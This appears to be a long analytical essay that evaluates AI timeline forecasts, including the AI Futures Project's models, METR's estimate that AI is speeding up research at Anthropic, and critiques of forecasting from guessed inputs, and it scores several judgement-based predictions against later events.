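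The forecasters disclosed how their judgement affected the results. They tried not to look at the output while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's output before setting his. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was overconfident. It gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. He also noted that the team had not updated the model's data on computation and staffing since December 2025.

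The dates moved only slightly overall in August. The group felt somewhat more confident because it had better methods. Less than three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic.

### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that a team equal to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work.

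METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR's chart, which appears in 凤凰网's Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), shows scores rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

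This estimate is sensitive to how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggested that this lower figure could arise because the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

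METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation.

Outsiders can check only a small part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains in its opening note that Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed details might help its competitors move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it listed which kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations.

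The public therefore has the index, with its error bars and alternative readings, but must rely on METR's statements for most of the rest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are among the redacted parts. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the investigation and had not seen the full report either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing too, and reads the public evidence as the part of a stronger case that METR had permission to show. METR's staff saw the rest and still settled on a doubling, which is a reason to trust the figure more than the public data alone would justify, although outsiders cannot examine the evidence the staff saw.

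Data from unreleased models affected even the public estimate, and raised an earlier estimate of 1.7 to 1.9. The data are also hard to reconcile with the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace, which a reader could argue from the released models alone.

This also means that outside forecasters had poorer information than the company. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the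 company's early warning threshold in July. The AI Futures Project published its August forecast without any of this.

### How badly the model missed

Lifland and colleagues calculated in November that METR's figures imply a 1.7x speed-up in overall progress due to AI. Roughly, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the excess is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, which gives a speed-up of about 1.7x. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. That forecast, less than three months old, receives a penalty of at least 4.6 bits under the logarithmic score.

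Speeding up overall AI progress by 1.7x requires an uplift in researchers' output of much more than 1.7x. Cotra explains that AI progress comes from both computation and better software. Suppose each contributes one unit a year, for a total of two. To double the total while computation still contributes one, software has to contribute three. But software progress depends on both researchers' work and the computation for their experiments. If these matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of researchers' output, so tripling software progress takes nine times the output. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster. Cotra estimated an uplift of about 10x, and Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x.

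The August model implied a much lower figure. Kokotajlo's inputs were a coding uplift of 2x, with the excess over 1x doubling every five months, which gives about 2.5x by November. The uplift for research as a whole should have been lower still, because AI helps with coding more than with other parts of research.

The size of the miss depends heavily on which of METR's estimates is right. The table applies the 80% share to each estimate, then applies Cotra's reasoning without her allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

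| Pace compared with before | Speed-up due to AI | Implied uplift for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest alternative) | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.3x | 2.7x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.7x | 6x |
| 2.9x (highest alternative) | 2.5x | 16x |

At 1.4x, the implied uplift is close to what the August inputs had projected. The speed-up due to AI is then about at the top of the 1.15x to 1.3x range that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected for this year. The forecasts were therefore roughly right under one defensible reading of the public data, but far too low under METR's preferred reading.

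The December 2025 rebuild moved the model's dates later, mainly by lowering the estimated speed-up from AI before coding was fully automated. If METR is right, that speed-up was higher than in nearly all the simulated runs, so the rebuild made the model worse in one important respect.

### Keeping only the runs that matched

Lifland and colleagues published five days after METR. They did not have time to rebuild the model again, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They kept the existing model, with the same ranges for every input, and discarded the simulated runs that did not show a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026, the dates became later, because most of the runs that reached 1.7x in November were growing faster than those two figures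 imply.

They compared this with several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks continues on trend | Late 2027 |
| Each ECI point adds more uplift than the last, as recently | July or December 2027 |
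| A small model by Tom Davidson, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
| August model, matching runs only | February 2027 |

Discarding the runs that don't match the evidence is a standard way to learn from it, and it works well when the model is basically right. If it is raining, a forecaster should ignore the simulations in which the day is dry. But here the evidence had less than a 4% chance under the model, so it is also evidence against the model.

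An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that before METR's report someone was 90% sure the model had the right structure, and gave the other 10% to a different account, such as a temporary boost or a misleading index. A reading of 1.7x had a 4% chance under the model and a 40% chance under the other account. The joint probabilities are 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so after the report this person should be only 47% sure of the model. The matching runs describe the future only if the model is right. In the remaining 53%, a boost might fade and the Superhuman AI Researcher might be years away.

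The surviving runs are also unusual. Of every 10,000 runs with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 400 reached 1.7x by November. They tend to have several inputs near the fast end of their ranges. In the median surviving run, AI's research taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026, but nobody has established that it did. If something the model leaves out caused the acceleration, the surviving runs will still reproduce it with these inputs and use them to project later progress.

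The authors knew this and looked in the post for what had gone wrong. They considered changes to the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. For their own forecasts, they used judgement to combine the filtered runs with the simpler methods. All of them now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with even odds of arrival by the end of 2028. The authors now also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

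Most of the simpler methods don't use the model, so they offer some protection if it is faulty. The research-taste extrapolation, however, is a simplified version of it. The methods offer less protection against faulty data, because almost all of them depend on measurements or surveys from Anthropic. Only the extrapolation of staff reports gives a date outside 2027.

### Objections to the new forecast

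Mowshowitz thought the forecasters should have been less surprised. In the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and people at the leading laboratories had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to early dates. He thought a large revision in November was right, but that it also showed the earlier forecasts had been mistaken. He added that a bottleneck might still appear, or that the estimates might be wrong.

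The most substantial criticism so far came on 22 November from Karthik Tadepalli, who had earlier published an explanation of METR's report that mostly endorsed it. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are changing their forecasts too quickly, and gives two main reasons.

The AI Futures Model treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that dominates human experts in every field (TED-AI) as more of the same research, so anything that speeds up AI research also brings TED-AI closer. People who expect a long wait usually dispute this, arguing that AI will need data from fields where experiments are slow and answers are hard to grade. METR's report has no bearing on this dispute because METR studied progress on well-specified tasks inside an AI company. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not tried to prove it. His objection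 is strong against the 35% to 65% probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027, but it does not apply to the forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

His other reason would weaken both forecasts. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation for training models, but companies also use computation for experiments, and Tadepalli thinks faster growth in that probably caused some of the acceleration. Cotra's reasoning gives experiment computation and researchers' output equal weight, so a fourfold increase in experiment computation beyond the usual growth would speed up software as much as a fourfold uplift from AI. If that happened, AI's share would be below 80%. The company would also have to keep increasing its experiment computation at the new rate to maintain the pace, whereas uplift from AI can lead to more uplift.

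Settling this would require knowing how much computation Anthropic has used for experiments since 2025, and the company treats such figures as confidential. Some of the forecast will be easier to check. A Superhuman AI Researcher appears by February 2027 in half of the filtered runs, so the lack of one that spring would count mildly against the filtered model. It would not yet count against the authors' own forecast, which extends to the end of the year.

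## What mathematics adds when the inputs are guesses

Every version of the *AI 2027* model has needed inputs that nobody could measure, so its forecasters guessed them and combined the guesses with equations and simulations. The model's critics and defenders agree on this, but they disagree about whether the mathematics makes the result more reliable than guessing the date directly or only makes it look more reliable.

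### Known rules and complex behaviour

dynomight argues that a model beats intuition under two conditions. The subject must follow well-understood rules, and those rules must produce behaviour too complex for a person to work out unaided.

The climate meets both conditions. Scientists basically understand how clouds, sea currents, ice and soil moisture behave, and a computer can work through all the interactions between them. The number of countries with nuclear weapons does not meet the first condition. A simulation would need the chance that Iran builds a weapon, the likely responses of Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Egypt, and similar estimates for Poland, South Korea, Japan and their neighbours. An error in any of these could ruin the result, so dynomight would rather trust a talented forecaster who starts from the past rate of proliferation and adjusts it.

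The time-horizon method in *AI 2027* meets neither condition. It mostly forecasts how fast one measured quantity will rise, but nobody knows the rule behind the rise, and a single rising curve isn't complex. dynomight thinks the mathematics even made the forecast look weaker than it was, because critics could attack its technicalities. In his view, anyone who accepts that AGI is imminent once AI can do year-long tasks should expect AGI soon unless the trend slows, whatever is wrong with the equations.

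That goes a little too far, because a trend that doesn't slow down can still lead to different dates. At METR's long-run pace of seven months per doubling, AI would reach a one-year horizon in late 2032. On the model's accelerating curve, it would do so in early 2028, almost five years sooner. Still, anyone can work this out by hand, which supports dynomight's main point that a simulation added little.

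His two conditions also leave out a simpler use of mathematics, showing what an assumption implies. For example, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as the accelerating curve assumes, then infinitely many doublings fit within ten times the length of the first. That is easy to miss without doing the calculation.

The newer AI Futures Model comes closer to meeting the second condition, because in it computation, coding and research skill all affect one another. It still fails the first, because the forecasters had to estimate the strength of many of those effects by judgement.

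### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

In *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), the programmer Taylor Lunt accused the forecasters of presenting guesses as statistics. Lunt's example came from the scenario's takeoff forecast, which estimates how quickly AI would improve once a superhuman coder exists. The forecast's first step is from that coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which must also match the best people at choosing experiments and interpreting results.

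In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) first guessed how long this step would take human researchers without AI help or extra computing power. They considered four cases.

| Case | Probability | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| The first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, or very close | 15% | 0 years |
| It needs new training that takes no more computation than before | 25% | 2 years |
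| It needs new training that takes much more computation | 30% | About 5 years |
| It needs a scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years |

The average is 0.15 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5 years. They also guessed that superhuman coders would make progress in AI software five times as fast. Dividing 3.5 years by five gives 0.7 years, or about eight months.

Lunt asked where these numbers came from, and why the third case got 30% rather than 0.001% or 99.999%. Lunt suspected that people who know almost nothing about four options give each about 25%. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated that the scientific advance would take years, because researchers had overcome many similar barriers in the past decade. Lunt saw no reason it couldn't take one month or 1,000 years.

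The table changes one guess at a time. Where a probability changes, the others keep their proportions.

| Guess changed | Average human work | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 years | 8 months |
| All four cases equally likely | 3 years | 7 months |
| Third case has a 0.001% chance | 2.9 years | 7 months |
| Third case has a 99.999% chance | 5 years | 12 months |
| Speed-up is 2.5x | 3.5 years | 17 months |
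| Scientific advance takes 50 years | 17 years | 3.4 years |
| Scientific advance takes 1,000 years | 302 years | 60 years |

The percentages that bothered Lunt have little effect on the average. Even absurd percentages for the third case leave it between three and five years, because none of the four cases takes longer than five. Dawes similarly found that formulas with random weights did well. The length of the slowest case affects the average much more, and Lunt was right that the evidence for it is thin.

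### How the published forecast reached four months

Lunt described the forecast as three or four years of human work sped up fivefold, giving 0.3 years. The published figure is 0.3 years, but dividing three or four years by five gives 0.6 to 0.8. The simulation differs from Lunt's description in two ways.

One is that research keeps getting faster during the step. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman researcher would make progress 25 times as fast as people alone, so they let the speed-up rise exponentially from 5x to 25x. If it rises in line with the work completed, then

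*actual wait = human work × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln(25/5) ≈ human work × 0.1*

This is equivalent to a constant speed-up of about ten. The other difference is that 0.3 years is a median. Kokotajlo and Lifland replaced the four cases with a 15% chance of no wait and an 85% chance of a wait centred on four years of human work, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10. The median of that mixture is about 3.4 years, and dividing by ten gives an actual wait of 0.34 years, or four months. The same calculation gives a 90th percentile of 0.96 years, close to the published 0.95.

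The median hides the guess that mattered most in the table. If the scientific advance takes 1,000 years, the average of the four cases rises to 302 years, but their median stays at five because 70% of the probability is still on five years or less. The slow cases show up only at the upper end of the range. Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also estimated the wait. Their combined median was 0.55 years, and their upper end was 2.1 years, more than twice the published upper end.

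Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the published range is also too narrow, because the simulation treats the speed-ups of 5x and 25x as exact. They had calculated a range of 3.4x to 10x for the first speed-up. The median wait is about five months at 3.4x and just under three months at 10x.

### Lifland's reply and the disclaimer

In the comments, Lifland agreed with Lunt that the takeoff forecast was based on guesswork. He argued that there is too little data to forecast AGI without a lot of guesswork, and that people have to base their expectations on something. He still considered the group's forecasts among the best available.

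Lifland did object to the word "arbitrary". He said the forecasters had spent more time on these questions than almost anyone, had some track record, and had drawn some of their guesses from surveys, though he called those surveys very non-robust. In another online discussion, he said that a model makes a forecaster's reasoning more transparent than a vague justification does.

The argument from transparency is the strongest of these, and one of the survey-based guesses shows why. Kokotajlo and Lifland wanted to know how much faster research would go if everyone at an AI company worked 30 times as fast with the same computers. Each researcher would then have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers had given a median of 60% for the pace they could keep up with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to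 40%, because researchers at leading companies probably depend more on computation. They then extended it from a tenth to a thirtieth:

*speed-up = 30 × 0.4*<sup>*log₁₀ 30*</sup>

They calculated the second factor as 0.22, which gives a speed-up of about 7x. The correct factor is 0.26, which gives nearly 8x. Using the poll's own 60% would give 14x, so their decision to depart from it almost halves the answer, while the arithmetic error changes it little. Readers can find both the decision and the error because the working is public.

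Readers still have to examine the model, though. The blogger who wrote *The practical value of flawed models* edited the timelines model's code to set the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero, because the curve seemed suspicious, but admits to having missed much of the strangeness that titotal later described.

Lifland's argument that he has thought about this for a long time is weaker. Kahneman and Klein require feedback before trusting an expert's intuition, and nobody has had feedback on how long it takes to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. A good forecasting record on other AI questions would be better evidence than long thought.

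Lifland also accepted that the summaries should have been clearer about the guesswork, and he proposed a disclaimer. In December 2025 the forecasters added it to the takeoff forecast and to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. According to the disclaimer, the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and involves high levels of uncertainty", and this is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

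Lunt had already replied that more disclaimers wouldn't help. *AI 2027* contained enough of them, but its structure contradicted them. Its statistics, footnotes, typography and 193 pages of research made it look like serious academic work, and most readers would never reach a disclaimer in the research pages. Lunt compared the forecasters to someone who claims to be highly uncertain about when they will die, but predicts it will happen on Thursday 5 January 2073, at three seconds past 4:18 pm.

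The comparison fits the scenario, which assigns events to particular months, better than it fits the research behind it. If superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, the takeoff forecast's median date for artificial superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% range from June 2027 to after 2100. That range makes it clear that the forecast is imprecise. But Lunt was right about how readers would behave, since many took 2027 for the authors' expected date despite a footnote on the title.

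Lunt also asked why anyone should forecast AGI at all if there isn't enough data. But Lunt was confident that superhuman coders would arrive at least ten years after 2027, which is a strong forecast. People who reject a model's date usually have another date in mind, which also rests on guesses.

### When errors accumulate and when they cancel

Lunt distrusts any argument that needs a long chain of reasoning, because each step adds uncertainty "until the whole thing is worthless". How much uncertainty each step adds depends on how the steps combine.

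The fivefold speed-up from superhuman coders is a good example, since Kokotajlo and Lifland built it by multiplying five guesses.

| Effect of superhuman coders on research | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Computing power can go wherever it is most useful at the time | 1.5–3 |
| Experiments can be smaller | 1.2–2 |
| Less computation goes to waste | 1.2–2 |
| Each experiment can test more | 1.1–1.5 |
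| Copies of the same AI share blind spots | 0.8–1 |

The product was 5.8x, with a 90% range of 3.4x to 10x, and they settled on 5x. If all five factors were at the bottom of their ranges, the product would be 1.9x, and if all were at the top it would be 18x. The simulated range is much narrower because it assumes that the errors are independent, so that a guess that is too high tends to offset one that is too low. In general, if each of *n* guesses may be wrong by a factor of *f*, their product may be wrong by about

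*f*<sup>*√n*</sup> *if the errors are independent, or f*<sup>*n*</sup> *if they all go the same way*

For four guesses that may each be wrong by a factor of two, that is a factor of 4 or a factor of 16.

When the same people make every guess from the same picture of how research works, their errors seem likely to be in the same direction. The takeoff forecast contains some evidence of this from a 2024 survey, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates of how much this would speed up AI progress averaged about 5x, but their estimates for the separate sources of the speed-up multiplied to about 14x.

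Kokotajlo and Lifland ran into the same problem. When they multiplied separate factors for a superhuman researcher, they got a speed-up of 417x, which they rejected as too high. Two other methods gave about 25x. Perhaps people who split a speed-up into factors count some of the benefits twice. They had used the same technique to get the 5.8x for superhuman coders, with no second method to check it. For the researcher, they did choose the number that gave the slower forecast. With 417x in place of 25x, the median wait would have been about two months.

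Errors grow even faster when a formula raises a guess to a power. The next milestone is a "superintelligent AI researcher", which must exceed the best human researchers by twice the gap between the best and the median. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that ten years of human research would produce an AI equal to a median researcher at a leading company, and that *x* more years would produce a superhuman one. Total research effort would then have grown by a factor of (10 + *x*)/10. For a gap twice as large, it has to grow by the square of that factor:

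*further years = (10 + x) × ((10 + x)/10)² − (10 + x)*

With *x* at five years, this gives 19 further years of human work. With *x* at ten years it gives 60, so doubling the guess roughly triples the answer. The 80% range for *x* was 1 to 25 years, and the range for the result was 2.3 to 380 years.

The last step, to artificial superintelligence, builds on this result and has a range of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years of human work. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the upper end was probably too high. Even so, the published median of about two months for this step is almost uninformative, and Lunt's description of the chain is fair here.

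Adding up steps leaves a smaller percentage error than multiplying factors. Suppose a forecast has three steps, each taking four months, give or take two. If the errors are independent, the total is 12 months, give or take about three and a half, which is an error of 29%, compared with 50% for each step. The errors cancel less in the takeoff forecast because the steps share some of their speed-ups, and because Kokotajlo and Lifland linked the human work in the first two steps.

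A long chain can therefore be informative if it mostly adds separate estimates, but it is suspect if it multiplies guesses made by the same people. Guessing the total directly provides a check, though it does not remove the uncertainty. In the survey, the direct answer was about a third of the product.

### Agreement between methods

Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted their figure of 25x partly because two methods "surprisingly converged", giving 26x and 24x. Both methods multiplied by the same factor of 2.5, which they estimated to be the gain from making every researcher as good as the best one. They based that estimate on answers from eight friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

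That shared factor didn't cause the agreement, since without it the methods give 10.4x and 9.6x. But the agreement isn't evidence for the factor, because if the true gain were 5, both results would be half what they should be and would still match. The methods' 90% ranges were 8x to 139x and 5x to 112x, and independent methods with ranges that wide would give results this close only about one time in twenty. The third method's result, 417x, agreed with neither.

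Kokotajlo made the same argument in August 2026, when time horizons, coding uplift and revenue all led him to nearly the same date for an Automated Coder. He wrote that he had only guessed the inputs and had not worked out in his head what dates they would give.

This argument has some merit. Kokotajlo and colleagues mentioned uplift and revenue as possible methods in April, before running them, so they probably didn't choose them because of the results they gave. The methods also use different data, with different weaknesses. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog trusted the revenue method least, because pilot projects and deals in which suppliers finance their own customers could raise revenue without AI improving. Those deals would not affect time horizons.

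The three methods are still far from independent. Each sets only how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The same model then calculates when AI will reach that level, using the same assumptions about computation, staff and algorithms. If those assumptions overstate the speed of progress, all three dates will be too early and will still agree.

Suppose the shared assumptions typically throw a forecast off by two years, and each method adds an independent error of one year. One method's typical error is then √(4 + 1), or about 2.2 years. Averaging three methods reduces it only to √(4 + 1/3), or about 2.1 years. Agreement between the methods suggests their separate errors are small, but it gives no information about the shared error.

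The forecasts suggest that the person choosing the inputs matters more than the method. In April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the Automated Coder were about two years apart, although they used the same model and much the same information. In August, one person's results from three methods were closer together than those two medians. A better test would give each method to a different forecaster who had not seen the others' results.

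The AI Futures Project called the similar dates a somewhat encouraging sign but said it was still very uncertain. It also acknowledged that the forecasters might have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their existing views.

The group had already revised forecasts that agreed with each other once before. The two versions of its April 2025 model gave similar medians, but both relied on a high estimate of how much AI would help with research early on. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the rebuilt model put full automation of coding about three to five years later, in significant part because the group had lowered that estimate. The group was also unprepared for METR's report on Anthropic, despite the three matching dates in August.

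## Predictions made by judgement and how they have fared

Some of the most discussed predictions about AI used little or no mathematics. The four below are detailed enough to compare with what has happened, although two still have a year or more to run.

| Forecaster | Published | Method | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2021 | A story that runs year by year to 2026 | None in the story |
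| Taylor Lunt | 2025 | A list for the end of 2027, based on regular use of AI | None |
| dynomight | 2025 | 50 curves drawn by hand on a chart | A full distribution |
| Ajeya Cotra | January 2026 | A trend adjusted by judgement, and a list of tasks | Percentiles for the trend, 80% or 20% for each task |

### Kokotajlo's story from 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* when GPT-3 was the leading language model and ChatGPT was more than a year away. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued this way to 2026. In an Asterisk interview about the results, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he defends writing forecasts as stories because stories are concrete. He argues that people who debate abstractions such as fast and slow takeoff often talk past each other, whereas two people who each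 write a story can see where they disagree.

Thane (2025), a reader who graded the story to decide how far to trust *AI 2027*, found it surprisingly prescient and listed these hits:

- People would keep arguing about whether language models understand anything.
- Developers would link many calls to a model into elaborate "bureaucracies", now called agent scaffolding.
- Models that reason before answering would appear.
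- Investors would pay for many apps built on language models that did not quite work.
- Models would have trouble acting independently and producing new ideas.
- People would dismiss frightening demonstrations, because models do so many silly things.
- Progress would slow down in 2024.

Several of these predictions are about what AI would fail to do, so Kokotajlo did not succeed just by being optimistic. But some of the correct ones look weaker after the last two years. By Anthropic's figures, the time horizon of its best model grew about 20-fold in the year after March 2024, so any lull ended early in 2024. Models were still poor at producing new ideas when Thane wrote, but in 2026 they have solved open problems in mathematics.

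Kokotajlo also predicted some progress too late. In his story, AI matches human experts at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero came close to that in November 2022. He expected useful AI assistants in 2026, which looks about right, since *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released this year, advertises help with online forms and calendars. He also expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate political territories, but this is hard to grade because he didn't specify how to measure the division.

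The story gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a score for it. Thane was also unsure how much credit it deserved, and asked whether a well-informed person in 2021 would have found it ordinary. Kokotajlo replied that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him at the time it seemed about right. That suggests much of his advantage came from knowing what insiders knew.

Lunt argues that the 2021 story did well because Kokotajlo relied on intuition, and that *AI 2027* is worse because it relies too much on logic and extrapolation. Kokotajlo, however, told Thane that the best way to make unusually good predictions is to watch the right things before other people do and then extrapolate simply. He had been looking at Cotra's work when he made the story's revenue prediction for 2023, so even that forecast drew partly on a model. Many more people watch AI now, so the same method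 should give him a smaller advantage.

### Lunt's list for the end of 2027

Lunt published his list of predictions in advance so that he could fairly claim credit for it at Christmas 2027. He expected the world to look much as it did in 2025, with no superintelligence and none of the dramatic events in *AI 2027*. He openly relied on intuition, claiming a feel for language models from using them on real programming problems, much as an experienced mechanic may know what is wrong with an engine from a clicking noise without being able to explain how.

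Lunt did offer a theory of what he was hearing, which distinguished "shallow" from "deep" thinking. Shallow thinking is recall and step-by-step logic, including arithmetic of any length. Deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes a new and useful connection, as in a clever joke or a scientific breakthrough. He thought that 90% of human thinking is shallow, and that language models had become very good at shallow thinking but had barely improved at deep thinking.

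Lunt blamed the models' design. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and information passes through them once for each piece of text the model produces. He compared this to working on a hard problem when your memory fails every ten seconds and you can write down only one word before each failure. Other readers replied that a model does not lose its work in this way, because each layer can use what the layer below computed for all the earlier text. Lunt then claimed only that the model loses some intermediate work and has to repeat it.

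*Think Fast*, a study using data up to April 2026, estimated how long a task models could complete without writing out any reasoning. Its median forecast was that they could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same team, already estimates roughly 15 to 40 minutes for the new model. Lunt always allowed that a new design might overcome the limits he described, so the result counts against his timing more than against his theory.

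The table sorts 11 of his predictions by their status in December 2026.

| Prediction for the end of 2027 | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not generate important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | Contradicted | AI has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | Contradicted | Agents have completed projects that would take people weeks or months |
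| AI is not meaningfully improving itself | Contradicted, if METR is right about Anthropic | METR attributes most of a doubled pace of progress to AI |
| AI has not fully automated AI research | Open | It has not done so yet |
| AI does not outperform most AI researchers or coders | Open | Models still do badly on work that needs judgement |
| Models still reason in ordinary text | Open | Developers could change this within a year |
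| AI can beat a wide variety of video games it has not played before | Open | It has finished some long games and does badly at others |
| Nothing particularly scary happens | Impossible to resolve | People disagree about what is scary |
| Models are still very stupid and make mistakes no five-year-old would make | Impossible to resolve | One bad answer confirms it, and no number of good answers refutes it |
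| AI cannot tell novel funny jokes or write clever prose | Impossible to resolve | It depends on the reader's taste |
| Lunt still believes AI makes him less than 25% more productive | Impossible for others to resolve | Only Lunt knows what he believes |

The first of these is the most damaging to Lunt's theory, because he had named breakthroughs as a product of deep thinking. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing open problems. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them, according to a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Lunt had told a reader that he would credit AI with a breakthrough only if the AI worked by itself, and proofs found by agents meet that condition.

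On software, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) mentions agents that wrote a C compiler and moved a large game to a new system. Lunt's own example was whether, by July 2027, anyone could make a game of 2025 quality in one month, which remains open.

Lunt's record of three contradictions and no confirmations is less bad than it looks, because he mostly predicted that things would *not* happen, and those predictions cannot come true before the end of 2027. In January 2026 he did report one early success. He had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to make a new icon match an old one, and it wrongly answered that the new icon's line thickness could not be changed and suggested altering the old icon instead. He wrote that a person who answered like this would deserve to lose their job. The answer was certainly bad, but any single bad answer would confirm the prediction it supports.

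### Evidence on Lunt's side

METR's latest update gives him better support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added open-ended tasks to METR's usual measurements. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

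Lunt's division into deep and shallow thinking doesn't explain this pattern very well. Proving an open conjecture surely needs new connections between ideas, yet AI can do it. Scoring other people's arguments sounds easier, but AI does it badly. A better explanation is that developers train models by rewarding success, which works best when software can check the answer. Software can check a proof or a program, but not whether a research direction is promising. Lunt noticed a real weakness in the models but misjudged which kinds of work it would affect.

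### What Lunt's missing probabilities cost

When a reader found some of Lunt's predictions ambiguous, Lunt replied that he was not placing bets and that the vague wording reflected his uncertainty. Kokotajlo asked Lunt when he expected a superhuman coder. Lunt said 2050, but called the figure essentially worthless and doubted that giving a number was better than saying "I don't know".

But Lunt's list cannot be scored because it doesn't include probabilities. If seven of ten predictions come true, a forecaster who gave each one 60% has a total logarithmic penalty of 9.1 bits, slightly better than the 10 bits for giving each one 50%. A forecaster who gave each one 95% has a penalty of 13.5 bits, which is much worse.

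It is also unclear how far Lunt disagreed with the people he was criticising. Lifland thought most of the list was right for the median case, because he had regarded *AI 2027* as roughly an 80th-percentile scenario for speed. An item's outcome is evidence about which of them to trust only if they had different levels of confidence in it, for example if Lunt was 95% sure and Lifland was 60% sure.

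Another reader gave rough probabilities for vaguely defined outcomes. They put 75% on a world that feels fairly normal at the end of 2027, and about 8% each on progress as fast as in *AI 2027*, some other strange future, and a collapse of confidence in AI.

### dynomight's 50 curves

dynomight also relied on judgement, but turned it into a forecast that others can score. He recommends drawing curves on METR's chart because it makes every assumption visible, and he published his own 50 along with a tool for drawing new ones.

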